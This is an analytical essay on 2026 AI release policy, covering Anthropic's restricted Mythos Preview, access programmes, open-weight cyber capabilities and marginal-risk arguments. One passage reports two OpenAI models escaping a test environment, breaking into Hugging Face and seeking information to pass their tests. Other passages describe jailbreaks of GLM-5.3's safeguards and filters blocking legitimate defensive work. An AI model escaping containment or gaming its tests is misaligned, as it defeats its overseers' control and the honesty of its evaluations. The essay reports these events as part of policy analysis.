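A rule like xAI's is easy to follow because it requires no test, and it protects the company's lead. It works as a safety measure only if a model becomes safe to publish once its developer has a better one. Grok-1 was probably safe to publish because it was never dangerous. But if a company built two dangerous models in a row, it would still publish the first under this rule once the second was ready.

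Anthropic brought out a successor to Mythos Preview after only two months, so under xAI's rule it would have published the weights of Mythos Preview in June 2026. That same month, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough to offer such a model to the public, even as a hosted service.

Waiting to publish a model gives its developer months of experience with how customers use it with safeguards in place. That experience is less useful for predicting what people will do once they can remove the safeguards. A company that publishes its older models still needs a fixed limit on how dangerous they may be. OpenAI applied such a limit when it tested gpt-oss, even though it had stronger models that it kept closed.

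### What could Mythos Preview do?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It did publish a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't offering commercially, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

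Defenders also want to find flaws, so this skill alone would have been a weak reason to restrict the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's own testers worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn a flaw into a working attack and then combine several of these attacks into a complete break-in. In the Linux kernel, for example, it linked several flaws so that an ordinary user could take full control of a machine.

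Some people suspected marketing. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which commenters recalled that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2. But Anthropic had better evidence than OpenAI did in 2019, because the makers of the software could check the flaws and had already fixed the three above. For many of the unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can compute the code again and confirm that the company had them in April.

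Outside assessments mostly supported the company. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a clear improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. The same tests showed that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing attacks. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

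### The first 200 organisations

Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. Its eleven founding partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

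Participants were to use the time to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open source software before criminals had a similar model. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open source security groups. Participants agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

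Glasswing participants used the model through Anthropic or one of three cloud companies and never received the weights. Meta had sent LLaMA's weights to researchers it approved, and lost control of the weights within days. A careless Glasswing participant might let an outsider use its account, but Anthropic could then close the account.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet the company's security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also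 got access.

By then the first participants had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them and writing repairs. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations predicted that attackers using AI would find and exploit flaws faster than most organisations could fix them. CyberScoop also reported that people had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, which ran on Opus 4.8, a model anyone could use. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10,000, since it may include many minor flaws, but some of the defensive work clearly didn't need the restricted model.

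In October, six months after the launch, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

### Who chooses the defenders?

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and organisations spent two months lobbying it for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Access may let a security company build products that its rivals cannot match, so CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks stood to gain over competitors that Anthropic had not admitted. Anthropic also gave access to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had invested in it or agreed to. These companies run much of the world's software, so Anthropic had a good security reason to include them, but outsiders could not check how it had weighed them against other applicants.

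Selected access also lets a company earn money from a model it considers dangerous. Axios described it as the best of both worlds for Anthropic and OpenAI, since both could sell their strongest models while keeping them from criminals.

Most defenders were left with weaker tools. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. If that means at least 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations it had admitted to Glasswing were at most one in a thousand. Anthropic argued that many participants maintain software that everyone else relies on, so a repair to Linux also protects a small hospital outside the programme. That is a good reason to admit those participants first. But the hospital still has to install the repair, and nobody in the programme was looking for flaws in software that only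 the hospital uses.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed in 2021 that a neutral body make the choice instead. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent organisation might be ideal for such work "in the medium term", and in October Anthropic was still taking the applications itself.

### How access widened

| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
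| 7 April | More than 50 organisations gained Mythos Preview | Defensive work only |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | Security requirements |
| 9 June | The public gained Fable 5; Glasswing participants could move to Mythos 5 | Fable 5 blocked many cybersecurity and biology requests |
| 12 June | All customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview not affected |
| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring access | – |
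| 21 August | Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code | They saw only the findings and suggested repairs |
| 6 October | Vetted security professionals could apply for Mythos 5.1 | Three tiers of access |
| 9 November | The public gained Fable 5.2; approved organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 | Fable 5.2 kept its cybersecurity and biology safeguards |

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. When a user asked Fable 5 about a blocked subject, Anthropic's system sent the question to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

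This release came a week after Anthropic wrote that nobody yet had safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release. The company seems to have solved the problem by giving up on precision, since a filter that blocks most security work doesn't have to distinguish attackers from defenders. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and would turn away some legitimate work.

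In August Anthropic added a way for customers to use the model's skills without direct access to the model. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest risk comes from users who can write their own requests, because they can steer the model towards an attack. Customers of Claude Security instead point the tool at code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They cannot ask for a working attack. The list could still help someone who had stolen the code, so the method depends on checking who owns it.

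### The order of 12 June

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after its public release. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and was an export control directive that cited national security. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad.

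Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic disabled them for every customer to make sure it complied. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they now needed a way to check users' nationality.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. *Claude Fable 5 Suspended* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Gaugr, attributes the order to an alleged jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). If so, the government was worried about the filters that had allowed Anthropic to release the model to the public.

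Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Most defenders waited longer for Mythos. Until October, only some verified American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to a summary on PyTorch's Korean forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

The government was able to withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic hosted it. This worries people who build on hosted models, since they lost a tool without warning and through no fault of their own. Customers who left Anthropic that month could instead download Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which no government can switch off.

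### Three tiers of approval

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously given vetted professionals looser safeguards on weaker models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says all three tiers of the new programme include Mythos 5.1. Each higher tier has fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as monitoring networks, responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software. Individual researchers can apply for it. People who test a client's defences by attacking them need Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. Glasswing's members moved to the top tier, Specialized Access.

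Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic keep data on their use. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as security specialists accepting closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Members of the lowest tier must also stop using API keys by 15 December 2026 and log in with a method that resists phishing. An API key works for anyone who has it, so a criminal who stole one could get the access that Anthropic had approved for somebody else.

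### OpenAI's verified users

OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Two months later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. They could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse fewer security tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI later made a similar version of GPT-5.5.

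Individuals and organisations can both apply. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's identity, organisation and security skills, the defensive work they plan to do, and the account they will use. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell the access or build it into a product for customers. Governments can apply under separate terms that limit them to defensive work.

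According to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, OpenAI responds to the criticism that it is choosing who gets an advantage by saying that it relies on objective identity checks, which should prevent arbitrary decisions. Checking identity is fairer than choosing partners one by one, and it gives far more people access. But identity checks don't show what someone intends to do, so OpenAI also has to judge whether the planned work is defensive, and its staff can disagree about that as easily as Anthropic's.

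### Did rivals overtake the delay?

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. The first rivals arrived sooner. GLM-5.3, whose weights came out on 28 August, matched Mythos at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. OpenAI's closed model Astra, which could do both, followed in September.

Glasswing's first participants therefore had 143 days before anyone could download a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws. The organisations that joined on 2 June had 87 days, slightly fewer than the 90 researchers commonly allow for fixing a single flaw. The professionals who could not apply until October got access to Mythos after criminals could download GLM-5.3.

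The delay still helped, because without it attackers would have had Mythos Preview in April, when defenders may not have known about any of the 10,000 flaws found by June. It would have helped more if Anthropic had admitted people faster, but each new user also meant another account that criminals could steal. Anthropic could reduce that risk by offering tools that return only findings and repairs, but it did not offer them with Mythos until a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

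### The pause of November 2026

Anthropic then paused public releases of new frontier models, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed on 30 November in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that the pause will last "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the programs that check requests and replies for harmful use. Amodei explained that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. The pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one new model while it improved its monitoring.

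Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. He said no particular incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). CyberScoop's article applies the six weeks to the release as well, but Amodei made the end of the release pause depend on better classifiers, not a date.

Amodei said what is missing, which makes his condition more specific than the "security and performance" reasons Meta gave for keeping Muse Wonder closed. But he didn't say what score the classifiers must reach, so outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to meeting its own standard. The pause also covers only general release, so the company could still offer a new model to approved users.

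Amodei wants the law to take some of these decisions away from companies. He proposed compulsory testing by the government or organisations it licenses, and a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Until such a law exists, he hopes Anthropic's example will put pressure on its competitors. Amodei (2026) argues that good practices spread because job candidates and customers prefer companies that follow them, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

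Investors did not seem to expect this pause to cost Anthropic much. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and their price rose on news of the pause, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have expected the pause to be short, or thought that a reputation for caution was worth more than a few weeks of sales.

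## Does publishing weights add risk if similar models are already available?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, but by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which was about as good at finding flaws in software. A company that publishes a similar model now can argue that it adds little danger because criminals already have one. Zuckerberg reasoned this way in 2024 when he proposed comparing models with a web search, and so did OpenAI when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. This reasoning works well for judging what a single release changes, but it is much less useful for deciding how dangerous open models may become over many releases.

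### How to measure the added risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes six steps for measuring marginal risk, meaning the risk open models add compared with closed models and older technology. Some of the 25 researchers worked at Meta, Hugging Face or the Open Source Initiative, which all favour open models. The researchers applied the steps to two threats as they stood in February 2024.

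| Step | Searching for software flaws | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, use a model to search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Hackers have long used automated tools for this | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images of women |
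| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layers of protection, and rewards for people who report flaws | Websites can remove the images, but little stops people from making them |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Several real incidents; people without skill can make images of a chosen person |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend themselves | Defenders can use models too, and have better access to their own systems | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
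| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| **Added risk** | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Four of the studies, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence about marginal risk. In the biological study, MIT researchers showed that an open model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but people could also find such information on the internet. In a companion article, also titled *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor's team called the MIT study "a cautionary tale". Two other studies from early 2024 compared language models with the internet and found that the models did not give people significantly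 better access to such information.

An incomplete study can still be right about the danger, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that it isn't enough evidence that open models increase that danger.

The US government took a similar view that July. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, assess it and prepare to act if the risks grew.

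Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. Their low rating for hacking is also out of date. In 2024 they knew of no criminals who had used an open model to automate the search for software flaws, and it was doubtful whether any open model was good enough. Z.ai's partners have since used open models to find more than 2,000 flaws in real software, and criminals can download the same models. The assumption in the sixth row now matters a great deal, because defenders have better tools only while closed models stay ahead of open ones.

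### A baseline that rises with every release

Suppose every developer follows the same rule: a new model may be at most 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one people can already download. If the starting level is 100, the first developer may go up to 110. The second compares its model with 110 and may go up to 121. After six releases the level has risen by about 77%, although every model passed:

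1.1<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.77

After eight releases it has more than doubled. A fixed limit of 150 would have stopped the fifth release, which reaches 161.

Real steps can be larger than 10%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into attacks, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2's score by about a third in July 2026, and GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3's by about two-thirds in August. The score therefore more than doubled between June and August. Developers who compare each model only with the latest release miss the total increase. This applies to any quantity that grows with each release, though a test score isn't itself a measure of risk.

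The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that closed models are a poor baseline for open ones, because a company can quickly withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous. It also rejects judging an open release against the developer's previous open release, calling this "a slippery slope". Tse and colleagues cite the 2026 edition of the safety report, by Bengio and colleagues, both for the view that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk and for the warning that small increases in risk can add up.

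Defenders of the marginal approach reasonably reply that if criminals can already download an equally dangerous model, a company that withholds its own protects nobody and deprives honest users of a tool that may be better or cheaper. The 77% figure also leaves out defensive measures. If people fix their software and improve their filters between releases, actual harm may stay level while the models improve. Kapoor and colleagues included the fifth step for this reason.

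The argument that similar models are already available works well for a company that only matches what is public, but less well for one that goes 10% beyond it. That company can still argue that someone else would soon have published an equally good model. But if all six companies reason this way, their own releases make that prediction true. A fixed limit, like the one OpenAI also applied to gpt-oss, avoids this problem.

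The same criticism partly applies to Tse and colleagues' recommendation of lighter checks for open models that are well behind the best closed ones. An open model that is a year behind in April 2027 will be about as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public. Tse and colleagues do advise developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold.

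### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public measurement of the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. AISI tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and looked for the closed models that did equally well.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, some suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge and some requiring more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models from February, four months before its release. The second was a set of simulated computer networks. The best known, The Last Ones, is a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Here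 GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has only a few such networks.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers software engineering, science and mathematics. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index and lists its estimates in *Open-weight models*.

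| Who measured | Open model | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, separate tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking, separate tasks | 5 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Overall | 4 on average |
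| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

It is hard to see a steady trend in these figures. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, when it was between 6 and 10 months. But Epoch AI estimated the overall gap at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and its latest figure for hacking is near the top of AISI's range.

The overall gap may also be larger than the usual tests suggest. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes it look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. CAISI's results fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on a public test of fixing software and 36 points behind on CAISI's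 own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The second test may be harder, so training on the questions may not explain all of the difference.

AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought in April. GLM-5.3 was the first real sign that they might. In a report for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6 to 7 month lag would put GLM-5.3 somewhat below Mythos Preview. Both could be right if GLM-5.3 can build such attacks but succeeds less often than Mythos Preview, as Z.ai's own figures suggest.

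### What a few months are worth

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. A bank with access to the best closed model has perhaps four to seven months to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before criminals can download a similar model. Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 lengthened this period by roughly a tenth.

Withholding a model's weights for longer helps only until somebody else publishes an equally good model. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2 from mid-June until the start of September, the eleven-week delay would have given defenders only about six extra weeks, because attackers would then have had the stronger Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish by 27 July. Companies could gain more by agreeing to wait together, although each would be tempted to publish first.

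The same dates show that publishing can add risk even if someone else would have published anyway. If the next equally good model is six weeks away, publishing now gives attackers six extra weeks. That is a small addition, but it might be serious if defenders were halfway through repairing something important.

An ability may also become much cheaper to use when open models gain it. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

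Defenders don't always have the full gap, because a repair can help an attacker. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from the victim. For software like this, the relevant time is the interval between the fix and the update, which an extra month before a model's release does not shorten.

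### What have people done with open models?

The evidence of misuse is strongest for sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues cite real incidents with victims, so establishing this harm doesn't require a forecast or a simulation. They also explain how open models contributed, which is that a person with no skill can download a version trained to depict a particular person.

There is little proof so far that hackers have succeeded with the help of open-weight models, though they do talk about using them. Axios reported that people on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, and some found it was enough to claim they wanted to protect their own company. These discussions show interest, but not that anyone used the model to break into a system. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who described the discussions to Axios, also said that much of the AI-written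 malware researchers had found in real use wasn't very good.

According to Axios, the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is stronger evidence of misuse because the attack was real. But an agent is a program that directs a model, and an open-source agent can direct a closed model, so it is unclear from this description whether open weights played any part.

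Controlled tests provide much better evidence of what is possible. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). No open model had done better in Irregular's tests. In July, Kimi K3 had completed all of The Last Ones, a test network, in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That network has weak defences and nobody monitoring it, so a real company should be harder to attack.

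Refusals would not have stopped an attacker for long. Fasano and colleagues used simple tricks to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same tricks failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but CAISI had found something similar in GLM-5.2. That model refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose but never refused any of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building a working attack.

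Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The warning is fair, because victims rarely learn which model an attacker used. Still, the lack of reports is probably some evidence of safety. If GLM-5.2 had let thousands of amateurs break into hospitals in the summer of 2026, the hospitals would have noticed. A moderate increase in ordinary crime, or a few skilled groups working faster, is harder to rule out. GLM-5.3 has also been public for only three months.

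### An open model in defence

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model followed a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attack records with leading closed models. This meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and none of the attackers' data or the login details in it left the company.

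The intruders were two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. They had escaped from a test environment and searched for information that would help them pass their tests, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). An open model helped to investigate the damage these closed models did.

This first-hand account of a real emergency is good evidence that open weights can help a defender, though it comes from a company whose business depends on open models. It is weaker evidence that only open weights could have helped. The obstacle was a filter, and a provider can relax its filters for verified users, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their access programmes. The marginal test applied to the risks of open models should also apply to their benefits. The open model added a lot for Hugging Face that week, but it would have added less for a company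 that already had approved access to a closed model, mainly the ability to keep its data on its own systems.

People also disagree about how much stopping one attack helps to stop others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI risk organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated. He says a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week.

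### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In his August 2026 letter for Meta, Zuckerberg makes a case for open models that doesn't depend on marginal risk. He says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose. If everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford better help. Similarly, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, they would use it to find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems.

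Criminals would have these models too. Zuckerberg answers that free societies have always let people own things they can misuse, and have relied on better-resourced police and armies to keep order. He expects, as he did in 2024, that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes a better model. He thinks restrictions would most harm what he calls "the long tail of systems", the small organisations that no company would choose as partners. Anthropic's experience supports him on this point, since Project Glasswing reached only a tiny share of the defenders the company thought would need such tools.

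He extends the idea to AI systems that might act against people. Many systems with different owners and goals can check one another, but if a laboratory keeps its best model to itself, there may be no other system able to check it. The strongest version of the argument is that published weights will help some criminals, but that this is a familiar problem societies can manage, and a smaller danger than a few companies or governments having power that nobody else can match.

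If the side with more computers gets more out of the same weights, as the argument about computing power assumes, this favours the police over a gang, but it also favours Meta over everyone who downloads its models. Publishing weights spreads knowledge and independence, but it spreads power much less if power depends on computers. Zuckerberg describes an extreme version of this problem. He writes that an AI system able to improve itself could gain an advantage over everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computing power. His remedy, which has little to do with open weights, is for several companies to build such systems at about the same time and use most of their computers for tasks that people choose.

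### When attack and defence don't keep pace

Defenders with more total resources can still fail, because an attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose defenders have 100 times as much computing power as a criminal group but must protect 1,000 networks. If they divide it evenly, each network gets a tenth of the computing power the group can use against it.

This calculation changes if all 1,000 networks run the same software, such as Linux, because defenders can pool their effort, find a flaw once and send everyone the fix. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore strongest for widely used software that updates itself quickly. It is weaker for a hospital with old equipment and programs that nobody else uses, even though the hospital can download the same model as its attackers.

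In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues argued that for some very capable models the risks of publication could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should at least begin by sharing them in ways that are easier to reverse. They doubted that the good record of open source software would carry over to AI, since people can usually patch a program but may have no comparable fix for the harm a model helps someone do. Kapoor and colleagues criticised the paper's treatment of cyberattacks because it didn't describe the existing risk or give evidence that open models added to it. That criticism concerns the size of the danger in 2023 and doesn't address the point that some harms are much harder to repair than others.

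Biology is the clearest example. A programmer can fix a software flaw in a day and copy the fix to a billion machines at almost no cost. After the release of a new virus, scientists have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. More computing power may speed up the design, but it does little for the other stages, while people keep catching the disease. Even if everybody had a superintelligent biologist, one person could start an epidemic that everyone else would need months to stop.

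Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and regulators to approve new treatments faster. These proposals are sensible, and they fit Kapoor and colleagues' observation that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack. Tse and colleagues give the example of requiring DNA manufacturers to check customers' orders. They add that open weights reduce the overall risk only if defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers obtain the models. But a company can publish a model before any government has taken these steps.

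Recent tests of open models reveal less about biology than about hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how useful they would be. AISI's estimate of four to seven months applies only to hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about anything else.

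## Are these policies consistent, and are they enough?

A company can usually justify publishing a model by pointing to a similar one that people can already download, or justify keeping it closed by describing how criminals might use it. Because both arguments are so easy to make, critics suspect companies of doing what suits their business and finding a safety reason afterwards.

### Risk or commercial position?

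To test this suspicion, suppose a company cares only about risk. It would close its models when tests reveal a new dangerous ability, and open them again when it has better safeguards or equally dangerous models are already public. A company that cares only about its commercial position would publish models while it is behind its rivals or has no paid access to offer, and keep its best model closed once customers will pay for it. The table compares these predictions with six decisions.

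| Decision | Does risk explain it? | Does commercial position explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes GPT-2 in steps, 2019 | Yes, it published larger versions as studies came in | Hardly, since it wasn't selling GPT-2 |
| OpenAI keeps GPT-3 closed after LLaMA leaks, 2023 | No, since a better model was already public | Yes, it was selling access |
| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, 2025 | Partly, since it delayed the release for tests | Yes, DeepSeek's open models had succeeded |
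| Meta becomes cautious about openness, July 2025 | Weakly, since it named no dangerous ability | Yes, Zuckerberg worried about helping competitors |
| Meta keeps Muse Spark closed, April 2026 | Yes, it had found dangerous abilities | Yes, it was starting to sell access |
| Meta publishes Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Only if safeguards or the alternatives had changed | Yes, it had two stronger models |

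The second row is the hardest to explain by risk. LLaMA beat GPT-3 on a set of tests, and anyone could download it from March 2023, so publishing GPT-3 after that would have added very little danger. OpenAI had no duty to publish an outdated model, but safety can't have been what stopped it, and it published no language model for another two years.

Competition and safety testing both help explain the gpt-oss release. Sam Altman changed his mind about openness after DeepSeek's success, and he didn't claim that open models had become safer. But OpenAI then spent time and money training harmful versions of gpt-oss to see how dangerous they could become. OpenAI seems to have decided to publish an open model because of competition, while the tests affected the date and could have stopped the release.

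Meta's more cautious stance on open release in 2025 surprised people who thought it was committed to openness on principle. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues, 30 July 2025) described Meta as having consistently taken an ideological position in favour of open weights. On the same day, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened.

Test results probably had not changed his mind. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta had released Llama 4 that spring without publishing any assessment of it against the company's own safety framework. But Meta's business had changed a good deal. Llama 4 had disappointed users, and in June Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and begun offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. This spending gave Meta a stronger reason to want income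 from its models.

Both explanations fit Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed in April 2026, but the October release is more informative. Muse Spark Open comes from a later version than the one Meta kept closed in April, and it is unlikely to contain less knowledge about weapons. If Meta decided on risk alone, something else must have changed in those six months. Meta may have found safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but it had not shown this when it published the weights. Similar models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, were public by then, but Meta didn't give this as a reason in its announcement. The commercial explanation fits the release without these extra assumptions, since it predicts that Meta would publish an older model and keep Muse Wonder closed.

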